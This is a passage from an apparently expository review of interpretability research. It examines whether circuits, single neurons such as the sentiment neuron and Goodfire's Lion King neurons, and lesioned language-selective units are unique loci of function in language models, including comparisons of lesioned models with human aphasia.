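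Circuits from different frequency levels shared on average between 37 and 76 percent of their connections, depending on the model. But repeated extractions at the same level shared only 1 to 3 percentage points more. Connections that appeared at only one level helped at the other levels 81 to 97 percent as much as at their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another frequency level. The four larger models then gave the second prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time.

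A method that always reports one mechanism would produce the same results, so Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their connections, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

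Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about the name task itself. Mahale kept the same model, GPT-2 small, and varied the analyst's choices, including how to rank connections, ablate them and measure success, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gave the main layers involved and how widely the circuit was spread.

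Two combinations of choices picked at random produced different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour was in the early layers, and the next most common was that it was in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but holding it fixed reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, statements about layers alone still differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random sets of connections.

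Mahale also responds directly to Makou and colleagues, arguing that versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two of Mahale's circuits agreed on 60 percent of sentences, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

This evidence for rival mechanisms is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits barely do the task, and circuits that guess will disagree whatever mechanism the model uses. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy rose with size from 51 to 95 percent. The agreement that Makou and colleagues found between circuits is no stronger as evidence. In the four larger models, their circuits averaged between 88 and 96 percent accuracy and agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. Circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to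 92 percent by chance.

Makou and colleagues provide better evidence for one mechanism because they exchanged connections and internal states, which Mahale did not try. However, they tested copying words of different frequency, not the name task. The two results are compatible, since changing how common the words are may not change the mechanism, while changing the analysis may produce circuits that describe the same mechanism badly. Changing the order of the names differs from both cases because Franco and colleagues traced different signals inside the intact model.

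### What "the circuit" can mean

The best-supported part of the 2022 finding is the last step, in which a few late heads read the remaining name and raise its score. The evidence from the heads' weights does not depend on any choice of ablation, and Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 performs this step, using a method without patching. The substitutions and the sentences with both names doubled also give good support to the claim that the model rules out the repeated name. How the model identifies the right name is less settled, because the signals differ with name order.

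Even the original tests contradicted the claim that these 26 heads are the complete circuit. The name movers' function is also not confined to those heads, because the backup heads can perform most of it. "The circuit" is best understood as a set of parts that accounts for most of a behaviour on a stated collection of sentences, under a stated form of ablation and measure of success. Wang and colleagues used the average over 15 patterns in both name orders and left the MLP blocks running.

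Different connections or shared attention heads are not enough to establish whether two circuits use the same mechanism. To find out, a researcher has to test each circuit on the sentences used to study the other and swap the signals that their parts carry.

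## The sentiment neuron and the Lion King neurons

Some localisation claims concern fewer parts than the 26 heads of the name circuit. In 2017 three researchers at OpenAI reported a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, removed 18 neurons from a large language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Neither experiment tested whether other parts of the model perform the same function.

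### The sentiment neuron

Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network, an older design than the transformer, carried the activations of 4,096 neurons forward from each character to the next. Its training did not include labels showing which reviews were favourable. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to sort labelled reviews using these activations, and found that most of its accuracy came from one neuron. A cut-off on that neuron alone correctly sorted 92.3 percent of a collection of film reviews, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons.

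They also held the neuron at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews were favourable or unfavourable accordingly. So sentiment could be read from the neuron, and changing its value was enough to steer the text.

Radford and colleagues went further and suggested that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in this neuron, because adding the other 4,095 improved the classifier by only 0.6 percentage points. That figure measures what the other neurons add to a classifier that already has the sentiment neuron, not how well they would do without it. A second thermometer in a room adds little to the first, but it gives the temperature just as well by itself.

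Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that removing the sentiment neuron from the classifier hardly changed its accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone.

A network can hold plenty of information about sentiment outside the sentiment neuron even if no other neuron stands out, because many weak signals can be combined. Suppose that each of 100 neurons sorts only 56 percent of reviews correctly by itself. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a classifier that adds up their activations will sort about 93 percent correctly. The gain would be smaller with real neurons, whose errors are not independent.

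Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier but left it running in the network. As the network read each review, the neuron's activity still fed into the other neurons at every character, so those neurons may have received their sentiment information from it. The experiment therefore shows that sentiment can also be read from other neurons, but not whether the network needs the sentiment neuron. To find out, a researcher would have to disable the neuron while the network reads and then train a new classifier on the remaining neurons.

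### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire's demonstration used Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the model answered the riddle with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. Goodfire had identified 18 "Lion King" neurons from an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. With these neurons removed, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

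The demonstration illustrates an argument about whether people can understand neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early and misread the best-known evidence for superposition. One famous neuron fired for both car fronts and cat faces, and nearly all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to respond to similar mixtures. Cammarata attributes these mixtures mainly to the model's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

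Cammarata counted each neuron in Qwen3-32B as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 90 percent of these units had one main job by a preliminary estimate, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be extensions of one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

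Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, makes a more cautious claim than the essay's title. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write that some neurons have several meanings, but that the important activations of most neurons serve one main role. They tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about the neurons.

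A neuron can have one clear job and share it with dozens of others, so none of this requires a function to be in only a few neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) support the idea of readable neurons but found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes a contribution that is easy to read but not specific to one fact. It adds "John" to the answer both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

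The number of neurons in use is also large. Tigges and colleagues disabled the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. The share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

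### What a comparison with random neurons shows

Removing 18 random neurons is a sensible control because it rules out that any damage of that size would change the answer, but it is an easy one to pass. If a model can lose most of its weaker activations on a given token with little harm, 18 random neurons will seldom include an important one. The result shows that the Lion King group matters to the answer, but it doesn't show that the group is related to lions.

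Yavuz shows how a group of neurons can pass this control without carrying any information about the question. The first of two studies used Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size of Goodfire's, and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when set to zero, and measured the score gap, here the right letter's score minus the wrong letter's.

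| What Yavuz did | Fall in the score gap |
|---|---|
| set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| set the 12 selected neurons to zero | 27% |
| gave them their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| gave them their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| gave them their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |

The selected neurons passed other common checks too. Their individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and they had similar effects when Yavuz reworded the questions. On ten new questions, setting the same neurons to zero lowered the score gap by 24 percent. But swapping their activity between questions had almost no effect.

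This happened because the neurons' activity was almost the same for every question. A neuron's activation typically differed from its average by 0.12, while its typical size was 2.53. Setting it to zero therefore moved it far outside its usual range, while swapping in its value from another question left it nearly unchanged. The neurons resemble part C of the three-part system, which is needed to produce the answer but computes none of it. Swapping values can only reveal information that differs between questions, so the neurons may still carry something that all the questions have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter.

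Yavuz calls the swap a content-matched control and recommends using it in addition to random neurons. The swap also changes how to interpret the success on new questions. That success would support the claim that the neurons help with capital questions in general, but it counts against the claim that they hold a particular country's capital, since such neurons should matter much less for questions about other countries.

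### All 4,096 subsets

Yavuz's second study used questions like Goodfire's, which a model must answer in two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then recall who killed his father. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions for three small models from different families, and kept the ones that a model answered correctly both as a whole and one step at a time.

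The three models could state nearly all the separate facts but could combine them for only about half of the questions. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Answering "Simba" is the same kind of mistake, so an intervention that only disrupts the second step might produce it, even if the neurons contain nothing about Simba.

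Yavuz mainly used patching rather than setting neurons to zero. The model first answered a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz then copied the activity of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the full question, only at the last token of the prompt. The score gap was now the score for "Scar" minus the score for "Simba", so a fall of more than 100 percent meant the model now preferred "Simba", which Yavuz calls a flip.

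Each of the 12 neurons can be patched or left alone, which gives 2^12 possible subsets. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets for every question. Goodfire's group of 18 would have 262,144.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer then begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
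| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over all questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions that two non-overlapping subsets can each flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fall in the score gap on the group's own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Fall in the score gap on other two-step questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

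The last two rows give medians. In 8 of the 28 cases where the whole group flipped the answer, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. Someone who found only one of those subsets, and showed that random neurons do nothing, would have all the evidence that Goodfire presented but would be wrong to call that subset the only one.

The groups were much more closely tied to their questions than the neurons in the first study were. Each group had a similar effect on rewordings of its question but little effect on other questions, as the table shows. So "Lion King neurons" is a fair name in the sense that these neurons affect that question more than the others Yavuz tried.

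It is less certain whether these neurons carry "Simba". Patching raised the score of the intermediate answer and lowered the score of the right one by similar amounts, which suggests it supplied some information about the intermediate answer. But Yavuz also patched the same neurons with their activity from a two-step question unrelated to Simba. The score gap then fell by a median of 85 percent in Qwen and Gemma and 92 percent in Llama, roughly half as much as with the matching question. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the right answer, as Yavuz acknowledges.

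Yavuz also tried zero ablation on a separately chosen group, and it was even more disruptive than patching. It lowered the right answer's score more and raised the intermediate answer's score less. When asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, the small Qwen model normally answered "Italy". After patching it began to write about Leonardo da Vinci, but after zero ablation it answered "France", which is neither the right answer nor the intermediate one.

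### Confidence and overlapping subsets

Yavuz found separate subsets that could each flip the answer more often when the model's confidence had been low. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a score gap below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases with a gap of 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the figures are only suggestive.

A simple calculation shows why confidence should matter. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the score gap by 1, and the effects are additive.

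| Score gap before patching | Neurons needed to flip the answer | Non-overlapping subsets that can each flip it | Is any one neuron necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 | no |
| 5.5 | 6 | 2 | no |
| 7.5 | 8 | none, as any two must share at least 4 | no |
| 11.5 | 12 | none, as only the full group works | all are |

The neurons contribute the same amount in every row, but a researcher who studied a confident answer would report that all 12 are indispensable, while one who studied an unsure answer would report four separate groups. The effects Yavuz measured grew smoothly as more neurons were patched, and the sum of the separate effects, scaled down a little, predicted most of the variation between subsets. Some of the apparent uniqueness in the confident cases may therefore reflect how large an effect was needed to change the answer rather than how the model produced it.

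The third row also shows that flipping subsets can all overlap without any single neuron being necessary. Any two of them share at least one neuron, yet the researcher can leave out any neuron and still flip the answer with eight of the others. Yavuz found that every pair of flipping subsets overlapped in nine of the confident cases, so the 12 selected neurons contained no two separate flipping subsets in those cases. That overlap alone does not show that any neuron belonged to every flipping subset.

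These results cannot show whether Goodfire's 18 neurons have substitutes, because Yavuz did not test them. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware, and the largest model Yavuz used had 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz also chose neurons differently, patched them instead of removing them, and drew only one random group for each question. Yavuz identified the alternative subsets from the score gap, without checking what the model would write. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons in the small Qwen model. Each produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons, so they are closer to variations on one set than to independent alternatives.

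Yavuz's criticism is fair but narrow. Goodfire showed that removing a certain group of neurons changes the answer, but according to Yavuz its write-up does not report how it chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what removing smaller groups would do. The essay's larger argument, that most neurons have a job people can describe, does not depend on those details. Arora, Wu and colleagues give separate support for using neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into simpler pieces.

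### Every explanation of a tiny network

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons but not every subset of a whole model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to examine completely. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. They asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. An explanation had to state both the algorithm and where it is in the network.

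One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 in either case.

| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Answer |
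|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two candidate algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate values, so a test of the network's internal activity should distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues tested both by swapping activity between inputs, much as in patching, and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, each in several places.

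They also worked in the opposite direction, finding parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and then looking for an interpretation of each part. Many different circuits reproduced the rule without error, and each had several valid interpretations, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

This is a more serious problem than a second set of neurons doing the same job, because it affects the test for whether a part computes the answer or only keeps the system running. Swapping activity can exclude many explanations and still leave several. But XOR has only four inputs, so there are only twelve ways to copy a value from one input's run into another's. A larger task allows many more swaps, and some explanations that pass on four inputs would probably fail on a thousand. The experiments prove that more than one explanation can meet the standards, but they do not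 show how often this happens in large language models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it only needs to predict what the network does or help people control it. The answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer the tone of a review needs only one neuron that works, even if others would also work. But when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability from a model, an overlooked second set of neurons could leave the ability in place.

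### When a location is unique

A part is the unique locus of a function if every set of parts that can produce the function includes it, and if it performs the function itself rather than only supplying what the function needs. Part C of the three-part system meets the first condition but not the second.

A researcher can sometimes test the first condition without trying every subset. To find out whether one of Yavuz's 12 neurons is necessary for a flip, the researcher could patch the other 11 together. If the answer does not flip, and patching more neurons never undoes a flip, then no smaller subset of those 11 can flip it either. Twelve such tests, one for each neuron, would replace the 4,096. But the shortcut fails if some neurons counteract others, as the negative heads do in the name circuit, and the researcher then has to test every subset. Either way, the result covers only the 12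 candidates. To show that a neuron is necessary in the whole model, the researcher would have to patch all the other neurons, leave that one alone, and find that the answer does not change.

Some locations are unique because of how the network is built. In a transformer, everything that affects the next token has to pass through the final vector at the last position. This is true of "Scar", "Paris" and every other answer the model gives, so identifying that location doesn't explain any particular ability. A useful claim of uniqueness must identify a place that one function needs and other functions can do without. Neither the sentiment neuron nor the Lion King group has met that standard.

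## Lesioning language models to imitate aphasia

The Lion King neurons affect the answer to one riddle. Other researchers claim more broadly that language models, like brains, contain parts specialised for language as a whole. They find these parts with a method from brain imaging, disable them, and compare the damage with aphasia.

### The functional localiser

Fedorenko's group finds each person's language areas with a functional localiser, a short test that compares brain activity during a task that needs a particular function with activity during a similar task that does not. For language, people read sentences and then strings of non-words, and the places that respond more strongly to the sentences count as language areas.

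AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, gave language models the same test in *The LLM Language Network* (2024), using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They measured how much each unit's activation differed between the sentences and the strings, relative to how much it varied anyway. They called the 1 percent of units that scored highest language-selective.

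A unit is one number in the running total that each layer of the model adds to, measured after a given layer. A Llama model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and 4,096 such numbers after each, or 131,072 units, so 1 percent is about 1,300. EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025) quotes AlKhamissi's estimate of fewer than 100 neurons, which does not fit these counts. Setting a unit to zero erases what that layer and all earlier layers added to it, so it does more damage than disabling one neuron in an MLP block.

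On new material, the selected units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled sentences and to grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense, as human language areas do. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. But sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, which non-words lack, and are much easier to predict. The localiser cannot show which of these differences a unit responds to.

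### Disabling the language-selective units

To test whether the units are necessary, AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion weights. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen units, with three draws per model. They scored the models on two tests of grammar and one of broader language understanding. These are the average scores over all models and tests.

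| Share of units disabled | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

Several models that had lost 1 percent of their units did little better than guessing at which sentence in a pair was grammatical. One of them continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but after random damage instead, the same model still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog.

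The units clearly matter to language, but comparing them with random units is an easy test to pass, as it was for the Lion King group. To show that the units are specific to language, the researchers would also need to find abilities that survive the damage. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, which is a major reason to think that the human language areas are specialised. Martin Schrimpf, who heads the EPFL laboratory, told the university's news service that the damaged models "could probably still work well on everything else", but acknowledged that the team had not tested this.

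AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt it. A language model receives every task as text, so one that can no longer understand sentences cannot do any of them. The units may therefore resemble part C of the three-part system, which the system uses for every answer.

### Localisers for reasoning and social understanding

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localisers from neuroscience. One compares hard sums with easy ones to find units for demanding reasoning. The other compares stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph to find units for thinking about other minds. Disabling the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of the ten models, and disabling the social understanding units did so in only four.

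A stricter control made these results look less convincing. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights, and also disabled the units that had responded least. Disabling the units that had responded most did not do significantly more harm than disabling random or least-active ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least-active units did significantly more harm. Disabling units chosen with sums even harmed social reasoning more than disabling units chosen with stories about beliefs.

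The localiser for social understanding had used only ten stories of each kind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger set of 1,400 items and tested 20 models. On average across the models, lesioning the selected units impaired both reasoning about minds and understanding what a speaker implies slightly more than lesioning the least-active units did, but only three of their eight versions of the localiser showed this difference. In the models they checked, the lesions also impaired tracking of objects' locations. Many stories about false beliefs involve an object that someone has moved, so the units may track objects rather than beliefs.

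### Symptoms after damage to different components

Aphasia takes different forms, so a closer comparison with patients requires examining the kinds of errors a damaged model makes. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about 1 billion weights each. They set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of one table of weights to zero, in one layer at a time. Each layer has seven such tables, four in its attention heads and three in its MLP block.

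The damaged models answered 20 prompts, including requests to describe a scene and repeat a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, checked 112,426 of their outputs for 21 symptoms from a test for aphasia. It also checked 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts from people with and without aphasia.

Damage to attention caused symptoms in 57 percent of responses, and damage to MLP blocks caused them in 59 percent. MLP damage produced more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage produced relatively more false starts and word fragments, which the test counts as problems of fluency and sound. This difference in the kinds of symptoms remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that had caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone did not explain it. But the difference was small, at 3.7 percentage points over all symptoms combined, or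 8.1 when they had destroyed a whole table.

The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Problems with grammar and meaning came mainly from damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and sound from damage about 60 percent of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging any single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

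The symptoms themselves were mostly unlike those of human aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank responses | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| cannot find the word | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Both columns include some responses from undamaged speakers or models, so the percentages understate the effects of damage. The figure for loops, however, may be too high because Roll and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable next token. Another team found that some intact models also get stuck in loops under this setting.

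The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller sample that speech specialists had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia type, but none of the 255 texts from models did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the forms of human aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and do not follow from the structure of language itself.

### Searching for lesions that look like Broca's aphasia

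In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), the other team chose the symptoms first and then searched for damage that would cause them. They asked 11 models, each with up to 13 billion weights, to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier to sort the answers into normal speech, three groups of aphasia, and "scrambles", broken output that no patient would produce.

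The researchers first disabled each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how much the answer came to resemble the target. They then disabled heads together, in ranked order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half. Finally, they restored any heads that did not have to be disabled to produce the effect.

They ran 66 searches, one for each combination of model, task and target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any kind). Fifty-four succeeded, including 15 of the 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of the 22 for Wernicke's. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers. With 101 heads disabled, one Llama model began its Cinderella story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still answered that it knew the story.

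A search like this can succeed even if no part of the model corresponds to a type of aphasia. If one random lesion in a hundred produces a Broca-like answer by chance, a researcher who tries 300 lesions has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Neurologists examining stroke patients also face a selection problem, because arteries determine which areas are damaged together, but they cannot keep trying lesions until the right symptom appears.

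Someone with Broca's aphasia has it whatever they are talking about, so new prompts can distinguish a real deficit from a lucky answer. The lesions found for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. They did cause general damage, lowering the models' median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition from 8.5 to 4. So the search had found lesions that damaged language, but they resembled a particular aphasia only in the answer used to select them.

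The lesions for the two types also overlapped. For the same model and task, the two lesions typically shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller one, about three times the number expected by chance. A head whose removal made an answer more Broca-like usually also made it more Wernicke-like. This is far from the double dissociation that would suggest separate parts for grammar and meaning.

### Restoring one head at a time

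The researchers also restored heads one at a time while a damaged model read the prompt. For 83 percent of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone ended the model's resemblance to the target. They take this as evidence that the heads work together as a circuit. But the search had already restored heads that weren't needed for the resemblance, so most of those left in the lesion were bound to seem indispensable.

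After one head was restored, the classifier labelled 80 percent of the models' new answers as scrambles and only 13 percent as normal speech. If a lesion had removed part of a model's ability to use grammar, restoring one head should have made its speech slightly more normal. The aphasia-like answers therefore depended on an exact combination of damage, and most small changes to it produced nonsense.

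Removing a randomly chosen pattern of activity from the damaged models also stopped 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions from producing their target symptom. If a symptom disappears when a head is restored, that is therefore poor evidence that the head had a specific role in it.

A different method carried over to new prompts much better. The researchers had intact models read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, took the difference in average activity, and added it to the models' activity as they wrote. With the Broca pattern added, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers to new prompts as Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 with the Wernicke pattern. This suggests the models represent how aphasic speech differs from normal speech, as a model that can imitate many styles might, but it does not show that they have a part whose loss would cause such speech.

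The two aphasia studies conflict less than they seem to. Roll and colleagues found no classical types in their scored sample of unselected lesions, while *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for rare combinations that produce those types. When Roll and colleagues deliberately looked for such cases, they also found that some lesions resembled some human types. The main disagreement is about interpretation, because *Language Impairment* describes the models' organisation as "functionally analogous" to the brain's. The failure on new prompts favours Roll and colleagues' interpretation.

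### Disputed types of aphasia

Even if a lesion reliably produced Broca-like text, that would not show that the model has a counterpart of Broca's area. Lasting Broca's aphasia comes from large lesions that may spare that area, and the name refers to a group of symptoms that often occur together. Roll and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the aphasia types are not natural kinds but categories drawn by clinicians, so they compared individual symptoms.

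The other team trained its classifier on the types, but had to merge conduction aphasia with anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words. Clinicians distinguish the two by asking patients to repeat things, and telling the story of Cinderella does not test repetition. The same output can also have different causes. If Isserlin was right that some patients choose a telegraphic style to save effort, a model that leaves out small words after losing 101 heads resembles them only in its output.

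### General damage and specific deficits

A model that has broken down will fail almost any test, including the one the researcher cares about. This problem is clearest in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models and brains process different languages in similar ways. The researchers used the internal activity of six models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then set to zero 1 percent of the weights that were important for all three languages. The correlation between the predicted and real scans fell by about 60 percent. It fell much less when they removed the same number of random weights.

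But the lesion had also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. In one of them, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. This model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so giving them all the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse, so it is not surprising that its activity no longer matched that of anyone's brain.

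Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two further controls. One would vary the amount of damage to see whether the effect on brain prediction grows with the loss of language ability. The other would compare different lesions that reduce the model's overall performance equally.

The EPFL scores allow a rough comparison of the second kind. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the top 0.125 percent of language-selective units lowered the average score from 71 to about 69, and so did disabling a random 1 percent. On each of the three tests, the two conditions differed by less than a point. The selected units therefore mattered about eight times as much per unit, but their loss caused the same pattern of failures. All three tests measure language, so a fair test of specialisation would also have to include other abilities.

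Cui and colleagues have better evidence from removing weights that were especially important for one language. The models still worked, but their accuracy in predicting brain activity fell most for native speakers of that language. A general breakdown would have affected all three groups. The effects were smaller and overlapped, with English and French more alike than either was to Chinese. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) found similar overlap across 57 languages, with syntactically similar languages sharing more of the units that models use to match verbs to their subjects.

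### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

The strongest recent evidence for specialised parts comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks such as arithmetic and logic, nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. In people, each of these four domains depends mainly on a different network of brain areas.

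Han and colleagues wrote each problem in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table", for instance, needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". They scored every neuron in the MLP blocks by multiplying two numbers:

score = (activation on version 1 − activation on version 2) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the versions and also influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model.

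Two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9 percent of the neurons selected for either task, compared with 3.0 percent for two tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone reproduced the four domains fairly accurately. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the result comes just from the different vocabulary of physical and social problems.

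To test whether the neurons mattered, they altered those selected for one task while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the other version of the problem, rather than with zero, which the neuron may never normally take. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. They repeated the test with zeros in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights.

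| Neurons selected for | Swapped: same domain | Swapped: other domains | Zeroed: same domain | Zeroed: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Swapping does more harm within a domain because it removes the right information and also gives the model misleading information. The larger drops therefore show that the neurons carry information that affects the answer, but they overstate how much the model depends on those neurons.

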